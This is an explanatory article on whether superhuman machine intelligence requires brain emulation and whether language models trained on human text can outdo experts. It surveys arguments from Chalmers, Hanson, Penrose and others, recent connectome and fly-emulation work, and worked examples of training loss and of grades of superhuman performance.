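# Whether superhuman machine intelligence requires brain emulation, and whether training on human text can produce it

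## What the two questions ask, and the terms they use

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do work for which people need intelligence. Its best-known systems at present are language models, programs that learn from a very large body of mostly human text to predict how a text goes on. Machines have beaten people at particular tasks for a long time, arithmetic being the oldest. The disagreement is over general ability, and over where a machine could get it. It turns on two questions:

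1. Must a machine copy the human brain before it can become more intelligent than people?
2. Can a language model that learns from what people have written do better than the experts among them?

Question 2 has two versions. In the first, the model learns only from human text. In the second, developers then also train it on problems whose answers a computer can check.

If superhuman intelligence requires copying a brain, then training on human text cannot produce it, because a language model does not copy a brain. But someone who thinks the brain is one workable design among many may still doubt that training on human writing can produce a machine more intelligent than the writers. They might expect superhuman machines to learn by acting in the world, or by some method nobody has found yet. An argument that brain emulation is unnecessary therefore removes only one objection to language models.

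### Copying a brain and borrowing from one

Whole brain emulation is the most literal way to copy a brain. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) describe scanning the structure of one particular brain in detail, building a software model from the scan, and running it. If the model is faithful enough, it will behave essentially as that brain would.

They define a simulation as something that reproduces what a system does, and an emulation as something that also reproduces the inner workings that make the system do it. Their strict definition treats a system as a state $x(t)$ that changes by a rule, $x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))$, where $I$ is the input, and that produces an output $O(t) = g(x(t))$. A second system, with rule $F$, simulates the first if the same inputs lead to the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if $F$ is also the same rule as $f$ once the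 states of the two systems are matched up. They relax this a little for brains, which are noisy and probably chaotic, so an emulation may drift away from the original as long as it stays within the range of what the original might have done.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between simulation and emulation with a hypothetical language model trained on one person's diary. The model could write in the diarist's style and repeat the diarist's opinions, but it would still be a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. Under the report's definition, a "whole" brain emulation must include at least 90% of the brain's neurons.

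A wiring map also falls short of emulation. In 2026, after the release of a map of the male fruit fly's central nervous system, videos of virtual flies playing computer games spread online. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explained that nobody had uploaded a fly. The map gives the number of connections between neurons, but not the exact strength and delay of each connection or the electrical properties of each cell.

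Brain-like AI, a looser idea, borrows principles from the brain without copying any particular brain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom outlined a version of it in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), ten years before his work with Sandberg. His version is an artificial neural network with learning rules like the brain's, a suitable starting structure, and a rich flow of sights and sounds from cameras and microphones. The network would learn much as a child does, without requiring a brain scan.

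A machine's design can borrow from the brain to different degrees. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of notes on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a range from very close copying, which gives an emulation, to taking only a few key insights, which might give a machine very unlike a human. Language models belong near the latter end. They are neural networks, so they share the brain's general plan of many simple connected units, but Zanichelli and colleagues note that typical networks of this sort have a single type of neuron and no concept of time. For Question 1, the claim that a machine must copy the brain is bold if "copy" means emulation, but language models already satisfy it if "copy" means borrowing a principle or two.

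### Sufficient routes and necessary routes

A route to superhuman machine intelligence is sufficient if taking it would produce that intelligence, and necessary if that intelligence can't be produced without it. The two are easy to confuse in the case of emulation because the best-known argument about emulation is only about sufficiency.

Chalmers (2010) argues in *The Singularity* that there will be AI, meaning a system at least as intelligent as an average human, unless a disaster or a decision to stop prevents it. The argument has three premises: the human brain is a machine, people will be able to emulate this machine before long (by which Chalmers means within centuries), and if they do emulate it, there will be AI.

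If every step of Chalmers's argument is right, emulation would produce human-level AI. The argument does not show that emulation is the only way to produce it, and Chalmers does not claim that it is. Nor does it show that an emulation would be more intelligent than people. Chalmers needs a further premise to get from AI to "AI+", a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Greater speed alone is not enough, because Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate. On this usage, an emulated brain that ran a thousand times faster but was otherwise unchanged would be no more intelligent.

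Sufficiency and necessity also require different evidence. A single working emulation of human ability would show that emulation is sufficient for human-level AI. To show that it is necessary for superhuman AI, one would have to rule out every other route, and a single superhuman machine built some other way would refute the claim. Question 2 is whether human text is sufficient, so a yes would not mean that text is the only way.

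### How a language model learns from text

A language model works with tokens, pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for each token that might come next. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose only three tokens can follow the words "The capital of Switzerland is".

| Next token | Probability | Loss if this token comes next | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
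|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Zurich | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.07 |
| Geneva | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.02 |

The loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next in the text. The loss is small if that token is "Bern", to which the model gave a high probability, and large if it is "Geneva", to which the model gave a low one. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, computes this loss across an enormous quantity of text and repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its probabilities, to reduce the average loss. A base model is one that has only been pretrained.

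The loss measures how well a model's probabilities fit what people wrote, and it reflects truth only as far as people write true things. Suppose that ten writers in the training text complete this sentence, seven with "Bern", two with "Zurich" and one with "Geneva". The probabilities in the table match those frequencies exactly and give an average loss of 0.80. A model that put 0.98 on "Bern" and 0.01 on each of the others would be closer to the truth about Switzerland, but its average loss would be higher, at 1.40.

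To produce text, the model draws a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats. The user or developer can adjust these probabilities with a setting called the sampling temperature, $T$. The program raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the model in the example gives a wrong capital about 9% of the time instead of 30%, and near zero it almost always answers "Bern". Changing the temperature doesn't change the model's parameters, but it can considerably change the model's score on a test, which matters when comparing models with the people they learned from.

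### Training after the text

A base model continues text but doesn't necessarily answer questions well, so developers train it further. One method is to pay people to write good answers to sample requests, then train the model to predict those answers too. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, still counts this as imitation, with extra weight on a small group of writers.

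In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The scores may come from people who rate the answers, or from a second model trained to predict their ratings. As Cunningham points out, the target is then how people judge answers, which can differ from how people write them.

The scores may also come from a verifier, a program that decides whether an answer is correct. It can compare the answer to a sum with the known result, or run a set of tests on a piece of software. Suppose the model tries a problem sixteen times and three attempts pass the check. Training then raises the probability of the token sequences in those three. This method, called reinforcement learning on checked answers, requires people to supply problems and a reliable way of checking the answers, but not written solutions for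 the model to imitate. If all sixteen attempts fail, there is no success to reinforce.

The strictest check on a mathematical proof comes from Lean, a formal language for writing theorems and proofs. A human or machine writes both in Lean, and a computer checks that every step follows from axioms, definitions or results already proved. It rejects a proof with even one gap. The check does not establish whether the formal theorem means what mathematicians intended, so people have to judge that by reading the statement and its definitions. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis (the 1859 conjecture about prime numbers) that appeared in November 2026 is written in Lean.

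### Four grades of "superhuman"

"Superhuman" means better than people at a stated task, but this leaves open which people. Cunningham distinguishes four grades, each using a different human standard. Here $a(q)$ is the correct answer to a question $q$, $\bar a(q)$ is the model's answer, and $\hat a_i(q)$ is the answer of person $i$ out of $m$ people. The model's error is $E[(a-\bar a)^2]$, the squared distance from the correct answer, averaged over the questions. The model reaches a grade if this error is no greater than the quantity for that grade in the table.

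| Grade | The model's error is no greater than | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | the average of the individual people's errors | $\frac{1}{m}\sum_i E[(a-\hat a_i)^2]$ |
| Medium | the error of the people's average answer | $E[(a-\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \hat a_i)^2]$ |
| Strong | the error of the best single person | $\min_i E[(a-\hat a_i)^2]$ |
| Super-strong | the error of the best person for each question | $E[\min_i (a-\hat a_i)^2]$ |

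(Cunningham's own formulas use two letters for the number of people and omit an absolute value in the last line. The versions here put both right.)

The grades differ when people know different things. For example, a forester, a surveyor and a violin maker might each estimate the age in years of a tree, a house and a violin, and a model might do the same.

| | Tree | House | Violin | Average squared error |
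|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 60 | 90 | 120 | |
| Forester | 60 | 93 | 123 | 6 |
| Surveyor | 66 | 90 | 126 | 24 |
| Violin maker | 63 | 96 | 120 | 15 |
| Average of the three answers | 63 | 93 | 123 | 9 |
| Closest of the three answers | 60 | 90 | 120 | 0 |
| Model | 62 | 92 | 122 | 4 |

The three people's errors average 15 and the model's error is 4, so the model is superhuman in the weak sense. It is also superhuman in the medium sense, because it beats their average answer (9), and in the strong sense, because it beats the forester, who is the best of them overall (6). It fails the super-strong test, which compares it with someone who could send each question to the right expert, because on each question at least one of the three people knows the exact age and the model is always two years out.

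Now suppose the surveyor guesses too low instead of too high, 54 for the tree and 114 for the violin. Each person's error is the same size as before, but the errors now partly cancel, so the error of the average answer drops from 9 to about 3.7. The same model still beats the best person but no longer beats the crowd. This is why, as Cunningham says, one cannot rank the medium and strong grades against each other.

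Even a super-strong model may not be a medium one. If two people guess 90 and 110 and the truth is 100, a model that answers 95 is closer than either of them, but the average of their guesses is exactly right. In general, a super-strong model is also strong, and a strong or medium model is also weak.

A model's grade also depends on which questions are included in the average. A model may reach the top grade on school algebra but fall short of the lowest on plumbing. For some tasks, human judgement is the standard of correctness. A sentence means roughly what competent readers take it to mean, so a model can be more consistent than individual readers on questions of ordinary meaning, but it is hard to see how it could know better than all of them. Cunningham considers the super-strong grade the interesting one, and the essay lists five mechanisms by which an imitator might reach one grade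 or another.

### Superintelligence

Cunningham's grades apply to one set of questions at a time, while a claim of superintelligence covers nearly all of them at once. In 1998 Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", expressly including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. His 2014 book, as given in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, defines it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Chalmers defines "AI++" by analogy, as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

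In his 1998 definition, Bostrom deliberately does not specify how a superintelligence is built. It could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it could be conscious or not. Companies and the scientific community do not qualify, although they can do things that no individual can. Bostrom argues that they are not intellects and that they do much worse than one person in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

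The definition requires greater breadth and a wider margin than any of Cunningham's grades. A model that narrowly outdid the best mathematician on every problem in a test would be super-strong on that test but still far from superintelligence. Most of the evidence on both questions concerns particular tasks, so its relevance to superintelligence depends on how far success at one task carries over to others.

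## The case that the brain must be copied

People confuse three claims about emulation. David Chalmers argues that emulating a brain would be enough to produce a machine as intelligent as a person. The economist Robin Hanson argues that emulations will probably arrive before any other AI of human ability. The third and strongest claim is that only a copy of the brain can work, and it is hard to find anyone who defends it without qualification. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves come fairly close to doing so. An argument by the physicist Roger Penrose seems to support the claim, but it would also rule out emulating a brain on a computer.

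### Chalmers's emulation argument

Chalmers defends each of the argument's three premises: that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it, and that an emulation would be AI.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Every other organ of the body seems to fit that description. Rejecting premise 1 requires a strong form of dualism, in which something nonphysical, such as consciousness, changes what the brain does. Chalmers has some sympathy for other forms of dualism but finds little evidence for this one, though he doesn't consider the matter settled.

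Premise 2 rests partly on the general progress of science and partly on a point of principle. If a computer can simulate physical processes at the smallest scale to any desired accuracy, it can emulate any machine this way. But simulating every molecule in a human brain is far beyond any computer, so in practice the premise depends on whether a much coarser description of the brain would be enough.

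Premise 3 is nearly true by definition, because an emulation reproduces roughly how a person behaves, and for this argument Chalmers measures intelligence only by behaviour. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block have argued that an emulation might have no mind. Chalmers disagrees, but adds that a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

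Chalmers names three other routes to AI (writing the program directly, evolving it, and machine learning) and doubts only the first. Emulation also has a weakness as a way to build machines more intelligent than people. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Past a certain point, improving an emulation only gives a more accurate copy of the same person, whereas improving a learning algorithm may give a more intelligent machine. Emulations might still help, for example by doing research at high speed or by allowing experiments on altered brains, but Chalmers concludes that some other method would have to supplement them.

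### Why Hanson expects emulations first

Hanson made the case in his 2016 book, *The Age of Em* ("em" is short for emulation). *When Simulations Replace Reality*, a Scientific American interview, summarizes it. To move an old program to a new computer, a programmer can either work out what the program does and write a new one, or write an emulator that makes the new computer behave like the old one. Writing the emulator requires no understanding of the program. Hanson wants to emulate the brain's "software" in the same way. This would require cheap computers, brain scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, and a model of how each kind of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. Hanson expected all three within roughly a century.

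The other half of the case is that other kinds of AI will take longer. In a talk on *The Age of Em*, Hanson said he had asked AI researchers how far their own subfields had come in twenty years. They typically answered 5 to 10% of the way to human ability. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

Some readers objected that even if emulations came first, they would invent AI that doesn't copy the brain within hours. Hanson replied in the Overcoming Bias post *Researcher Returns Diminish*. The world economy doubles about every fifteen years, so three centuries of AI research correspond to about twenty doublings. If emulations arrive halfway, ten doublings remain. An economy of emulations might double every month and finish in ten months, but the emulations would run so fast that they would experience those months as ten centuries or more. Adding researchers wouldn't help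 much either. In some measured cases, progress grows roughly with the square root of the number of researchers, so a hundred times as many researchers would make progress only ten times as fast.

In a later Overcoming Bias post, *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, Hanson raised his probability that the book would be a useful guide to the future from at least 5% to 80%. Computers have an advantage over people partly because their hardware keeps improving while brains stay the same. Emulations would run on the same hardware as other software, so Hanson thinks they could compete with it for a long time. This assumes that no single team suddenly discovers how to build general AI.

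Hanson still considers brain emulation more likely than language models to reach human-level AI first, though language models have narrowed the gap. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written when GPT-3, an early large language model, was still news, Hanson gave roughly 2150 as the median date for human-level AI and called emulations "a bit more likely" to get there first. Hanson had left graduate school for AI research in 1983 after reading about impressive demonstrations, but had since concluded that similar ones appear every decade. Hanson thought a better indicator was the share of world income going to AI rather than to workers, which was tiny and rising slowly. Hanson was still giving a talk on the book in 2026, as recorded in *The Age of EM*.

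The argument is weakest in assuming a steady rate of progress. Hanson extrapolated from decades of work that came before language models, and AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, which would be surprising if the field had centuries to go. Income may well be a better guide to the economy as a whole, but it lags behind ability because firms take time to adopt new technology. In Info-Tech Research Group's *Our Guest Robin Hanson Discusses*, Hanson says he also writes about emulations because they are much easier to predict than other kinds of AI. That is a good reason to study them, but it does not make them more likely to come first. Even if they did come first, that would not show they were necessary, since Hanson expects AI that isn't based on emulation to arrive eventually.

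### The only known example, and the complexity brake

The best case for necessity starts from the fact that for most of the history of AI, the human brain was the only known example of general intelligence, and nobody knew which of its features mattered. An engineer who left some of them out might omit the essential one, whereas a complete copy would include it. Sandberg and Bostrom made a related point in 2008, writing that emulation had a well-defined goal while AI had no "clear metric of how far we are from success" (quoted in Eric Mandelbaum's *Everything and More*, 2022). Chalmers also granted in 2010 that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult. This was a fair argument for betting on emulation, but it is a weak argument for necessity, because one example of a thing cannot show that there is only one way to make it.

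In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Allen and Greaves added a reason to expect slow progress. They were replying to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected superhuman AI by 2045. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that faster computers are not enough without the right software. People could get that software by understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch.

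They thought the understanding would come slowly because of a "complexity brake". In the passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they say that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons, which makes the task harder as research advances. On this view, neuroscience will not progress exponentially even if computing power does.

Whether the brake would also slow emulation depends on how much understanding emulation needs. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that it needs none, because scanning lets people model systems they do not understand. Allen and Greaves had already argued, in a passage quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight, because one also has to know how the parts work together. According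 to Mandelbaum, Sandberg has taken a position between the two, that emulation requires understanding the brain's component parts and how they interact, but not a total understanding of the brain.

Allen and Greaves did not treat the brain as the only way, since they list creating an equivalent from scratch among the possible routes. They come closest to that view in a sentence reproduced in *Existential risk from AI*, where they write that on anything like Kurzweil's timeline "we absolutely require" much faster progress in understanding every facet of the brain, but that claim is about timing. Language models are an example of the from-scratch route. Their developers needed very little neuroscience, so the complexity brake has had little chance to slow them.

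### Penrose and Gödel's theorem

Penrose's argument is about what computers can do in principle. It relies on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931 about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules from which a computer could list every theorem. For any formal system $F$ that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence $G_F$ that amounts to "$F$ does not prove this sentence". If $F$ is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation, then it cannot prove $G_F$, so $G_F$ is true.

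The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from this in 1961 that people are more than machines. Penrose developed the idea in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In outline:

1. Suppose that a formal system $F$ captures everything that human mathematicians can establish.
2. Mathematicians can see that their methods are sound, and therefore that $F$ is consistent.
3. So they can see that $G_F$ is true.
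4. But $F$ cannot prove $G_F$, so it does not capture everything they can establish after all.

Penrose concludes that mathematical insight is not a computation and suggests that it depends on quantum processes in the brain that no computer can simulate.

Most critics attack step 2. Mathematicians can prove $\mathrm{Con}(F) \rightarrow G_F$, where $\mathrm{Con}(F)$ means that $F$ is consistent, but $F$ can prove that as well. To get further than $F$, they must know that $F$ is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960 that they may have no way to know this if $F$ is complicated enough, and a system that captured all of human mathematics would be very complicated. Mathematicians can also be wrongly confident that a system is consistent. Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, built a system on axioms that seemed evident, and Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it.

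Paul Benacerraf drew the more modest conclusion that if people are machines, they can't know which machines they are. Alan Turing had argued in the 1940s that Gödel's theorem restricts only machines that never make mistakes, and that mathematicians do make them. A machine that guesses, makes mistakes and corrects itself, as mathematicians do, need not correspond to a consistent system.

Chalmers replies that AI need not be a computer program. Even if Penrose is right that the brain uses some noncomputable physical process, engineers could in principle build a device that uses it too.

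This reply also shows that Penrose's argument gives little support to emulation. An emulation running on an ordinary computer is a computation, so if insight is not computable, the emulation would lack it, however accurate the scan. People would have to copy an unknown physical process instead. The argument also allows computers to do a great deal of mathematics. It does not identify any ordinary open problem that a computer cannot solve, and the open problems that AI has now solved evidently did not require a noncomputable process.

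### What an emulation takes

Mapping a brain's structure destroys the brain. A laboratory preserves the brain chemically after death, cuts it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick, and photographs each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software then lines up the images and follows each neuron from slice to slice. The software makes mistakes, such as joining two cells or losing a branch, so people check and correct the result, a step called proofreading. The product is a connectome, a diagram of which neurons connect to which.

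The next step is to assign properties to the cells and connections. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that electron microscopy reveals little of the chemistry that determines how strong a connection is or how easily a neuron fires. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue until a light microscope can show the connections, and preserves chemical labels. Recordings from living animals supply some of the missing values and are also needed later to test the finished model.

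To run the model, a programmer chooses equations for the neurons. A common and very simple choice is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron:

$$\tau \frac{dV_i}{dt} = -(V_i - V_{\text{rest}}) + \sum_j w_{ij}\, s_j(t)$$

Here $V_i$ is the voltage of neuron $i$, which leaks back towards a resting value $V_{\text{rest}}$ at a speed set by $\tau$. $s_j(t)$ is a pulse whenever neuron $j$ fires, and $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from $j$ to $i$. When $V_i$ reaches a threshold, neuron $i$ fires and its voltage resets. The connectome gives only the number of synapses (points of contact between neurons) in each connection, so modellers often set $w_{ij}$ to that number times a constant. If the $w_{ij}$ never change, the model cannot learn.

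Finally, the model needs a body, real or simulated, to supply its senses and carry out its movements.

### Worm, fly and mouse

All this was largely theoretical when Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their roadmap in 2008. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. The table combines their figures with neuron counts from *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website of their report.

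| Animal | Neurons | Wiring diagram | Largest recordings of single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | complete, about ten times over | about half the nervous system |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | scanned, proofreading under way | about 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | complete for both sexes | tens of thousands of neurons |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | about a million neurons |
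| Human | about 86 billion | one cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully proofread | very small regions, in patients |

Biologists published the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986. Simulated worms now reproduce some basic behaviours, but an essay on the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 repeats a common complaint that there is still "no convincing digital worm". If forty years with a map of 300 neurons have not been enough to produce one, the lack of a map cannot be the main obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues think the obstacle is a shortage of data on how neurons behave, especially data on structure and activity from the same animal.

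Emulation has advanced fastest in the fly. The connectome of the male's whole central nervous system, with 166,700 neurons, appeared in *Cell* in September 2026 after ten years of work. Proofreading alone took 44 person-years, according to 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了* (2026), a Chinese technology report. Six months earlier, the San Francisco company Eon Systems had connected a model of the female's brain to a simulated body. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the model's 139,255 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons make the simulated fly walk, turn and groom its antennae. The model has no rules for changing its connections, so the simulated fly can't form a memory.

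It is hard to know how much of such behaviour comes from the wiring. Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, tested this by connecting a worm's connectome to a simulated fly body through an artificial neural network. The network learned by trial and error to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated fly walked like a real one, although a worm has no legs and its wiring contains nothing about walking. Lifelike movement is therefore poor evidence of emulation when a trained component sits between the brain and the body. Similar caution applies to the fly videos of September 2026. Mineault found that most of those with available code lacked a full loop from sensation to movement, and the creator of one admitted that it had been overtrained on a single piece of music.

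A better test compares activity inside the model with activity in a real fly. In the *China Science Daily* report *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, 许 (2026) describes two steps in this direction by Mason McGill and others at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia. In 2024 they and colleagues in Tübingen built a network with the wiring of the fly's visual system and gave it the task of detecting moving objects in video. Its neurons' activity patterns then matched recordings from living flies. In November 2026 McGill presented an extension of this work to movement, for which the team had linked each of 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that control it. When they prompted the simulated fly to walk left or right, neurons running down from the brain became active much as they do in a real fly. Activating those neurons artificially made the simulated fly turn. This is good evidence that researchers can use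 wiring and a guess about what a circuit is for to recover some of what the scan leaves out. The evidence covers particular circuits and not a whole animal that learns.

Cost is a serious problem for copying a mouse brain, even before anyone tries to run a model. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, of $200–300 million to image the brain and another $7–21 billion for proofreading, or $100–300 per neuron. Software has since improved, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that proofreading a cubic millimetre of tissue now costs about as much as imaging it. But nobody has a comparable solution for recording activity. A surgeon can't put a microscope into every part of a living mouse's brain, so researchers would have to infer most of its activity from structure, which they don't yet know how to do.

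Forecasts for emulating a brain vary with its size. Zanichelli and colleagues think faithful models of brains with under a million neurons are plausible within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars (one of them, Philip Shiu, holds equity in Eon Systems). For the human brain, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* suggests emulation is a few decades away. In 2014, Sandberg estimated even odds of it by 2064. If copying a brain were the only route to superhuman machines, they would probably be at least a few decades away.

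### Whether a wiring diagram would be enough

Mandelbaum asks whether a person's connectome would be enough to reproduce that person's mind, even if scanning were cheap. Sandberg and Bostrom had required a model that includes all the "relevant properties" of the brain, but Mandelbaum objects that nobody knows which properties those are. Emulation is a very hard engineering problem even if only the connections between neurons matter, and it may be out of reach for much longer if the chemistry matters too, perhaps down to single molecules.

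The argument depends on functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in the mind. Mandelbaum finds this plausible for beliefs. A state would hardly count as a belief if perception never caused it, it supported no inferences, and it never combined with desires to produce action. Silicon could presumably play that role. Functionalism is less plausible for experiences such as seeing green, where the role seems to leave something out. Whether an emulation would have experiences therefore depends on which theory of consciousness is true. If a biological theory is true, the material may matter as well as the wiring.

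Mandelbaum is less worried by the idea that thinking depends on the body. An emulation would need a suitable body and surroundings, but anyone able to copy a whole brain could probably provide both.

These doubts weaken hopes of immortality more than the claim that emulation would produce intelligence. Mandelbaum accepts that a connectome that reproduced only beliefs and desires could still give an artificial intelligence, and Chalmers's behavioural standard does not require experience. The chemistry is a problem for intelligence only if it changes what the brain does. Neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how whole groups of neurons respond, do change behaviour, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that most models still omit them.

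## The case that the brain need not be copied

The case against having to copy the brain has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligence is a matter of what a system can do.
2. Different mechanisms can do the same thing.
3. Evolution found one mechanism for intelligence while working under limits that engineers do not share.
4. So copying the brain's mechanism is one route to intelligence among several.

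The premises support the conclusion but do not prove it. Even if most functions have several possible mechanisms, intelligence might have only one, or it might have a second that people never find. Someone who accepts all three premises still has to say what the other mechanisms are and whether anyone can build them.

### Judging intelligence by what it does

Premise 1 is the behavioural standard Chalmers used. Ned Block imagined a counterexample to it, a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a huge table. Its replies are as sensible as a person's, but it never works anything out, and most people would hesitate to call it intelligent.

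Nobody could build such a lookup table, though. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows $10^{500}$ sequences of 100 words, and the observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Any real machine that replies sensibly to almost anything must therefore use a cleverer method than looking up answers.

How a machine gets its answers still matters when people interpret its test results. Two students can get the same mark, one by understanding the subject and the other by memorising past papers, but only the first will cope with a new kind of question. This is a reason to test machines on unfamiliar problems, but not a reason to think they must resemble brains. Since "superhuman" here means better than people at a stated task, premise 1 is fairly safe.

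### One function, several mechanisms

Philosophers call premise 2 multiple realisability. Hilary Putnam argued in the 1960s that pain can't be one particular state of the human brain, because an octopus can presumably feel pain although its nervous system is very unlike a human's.

Arithmetic is a plainer example. A person might multiply 13 by 11 by adding 130 and 13 to get 143. A chip gets the same answer by writing the numbers in binary, as 1101 and 1011, and adding three shifted copies of the first, worth 13, 26 and 104.

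A sceptic can reply that multiplication is an easy case. The broader the function, the fewer mechanisms may be able to perform it, and a machine that does everything a person can do might have to share much of the brain's organisation. Even the octopus, which is good at puzzles, thinks with neurons. This worry is reasonable, but it is a better argument for borrowing from the brain than for emulating it.

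In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), a set of partly imaginary arguments with forecasters, one character suggests the extreme view that the only way to get general intelligence in a computer may be to simulate the brain "neurotransmitter-by-neurotransmitter", since the brain is the only proof that such intelligence is possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher best known for warning about AI's dangers, replies that an upload of a particular person might need that much detail, but that it would be surprising if general intelligence used every one of those chemical flows and no simpler design could do without them.

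### What evolution had to work with

Yudkowsky also explains why engineers might do better than evolution. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so anything the brain does in a moment of perception can take no more than about 100 steps in a row. The brain makes up for this by doing a vast number of things at once. A chip can carry out billions of steps in a row each second. A fast machine can do 1,000 independent operations one after another instead of all at once, but 1,000 slow machines can't speed up a calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before.

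Neurons are noisy, and it is easier to imitate noisy parts with precise ones than the reverse. Yudkowsky estimates that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit for its temperature allows.

All this suggests that better designs than the brain exist, but not how to find one, and evolution had an enormous amount of time to search. The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth does not show that it was easy to find, because intelligent life will always look back on a history in which intelligence evolved, however unlikely that was. For this reason, Bostrom warned in his 2014 book against relying on the argument, which people sometimes make, that if a blind process found intelligence, engineers with foresight should find it too.

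### Aircraft and birds

The most familiar argument against copying the brain is that aircraft fly without flapping their wings. In *Against Whole Brain Emulation*, Tyler notes that engineers did not learn to fly by scanning birds, that submarines do not closely resemble fish, and that water filters do not closely resemble kidneys. Tyler therefore thinks it would be strange if machine intelligence turned out much like human intelligence.

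But flight may have been an easier problem. It has a simple physical measure, because an aircraft flies level when its lift equals its weight, and lift follows a short formula:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho v^2 S C_L$$

Here $\rho$ is the density of the air, $v$ the speed, $S$ the area of the wing, and $C_L$ a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle. Engineers can measure $C_L$ on a small wing in a wind tunnel, as the Wright brothers did in 1901, and then calculate how fast a full-sized wing must move. Researchers have no such formula for intelligence and no agreed unit for measuring it.

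Developers of language models do have a partial substitute for the wind tunnel. A model's average loss falls predictably as the model, its training text and the computing power grow, so small models help predict how well a large one will do. Reducing the loss has also improved many abilities besides predicting text.

The other difference is that engineers understood lift, though less well than the analogy suggests. The modern mathematical theory of lift was still taking shape when the Wrights flew in 1903, and they relied heavily on measurement. They also got the idea for their controls from the way birds twist their wings to balance.

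Intelligence is less well understood today than lift was in 1903. This would be a serious obstacle if people had to design an intelligent machine part by part, but they can produce much of the mechanism through training, as farmers bred better wheat long before anyone understood genes. The flight analogy is a good reply to the claim that a machine must copy its natural example, but it can't show that intelligence is as easy to reach by another route as flight was.

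### Which kind of AI would come first

Research on brain emulation might produce another kind of AI before it produces an emulation. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) compares what three routes to artificial general intelligence require.

| Route | Main requirements | Knowledge of the brain |
|---|---|---|
| AI designed from scratch | computers, AI research | none |
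| Brain-like AI | computers, neuroscience | general principles |
| Whole brain emulation | more powerful computers, neuroscience, probably microscopic probes | fine detail |

Researchers trying to emulate a brain have to learn how each type of neuron responds to its inputs, how connections change with experience, and which chemicals matter. Long before they finish, they may understand the brain's learning well enough to write a program that learns in a similar way. An emulation missing an important part would fail, but Eth notes that the builders of brain-like AI could fill such a gap with another algorithm that does the same job.

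According to Eth, Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that pushing for emulation might accidentally produce brain-like AI, which he considered more dangerous than either emulation or AI designed from scratch. That risk gave even someone who thought emulation was safest a reason to prefer AI designed from scratch.

The argument fails if emulation needs very little understanding, as Hanson's comparison with moving old software to a new computer implies. Eth's distinction between detail and principles allows for this, since researchers could record the brain's details without understanding its principles. If scanning became cheap while theory did not advance, emulation could arrive first.

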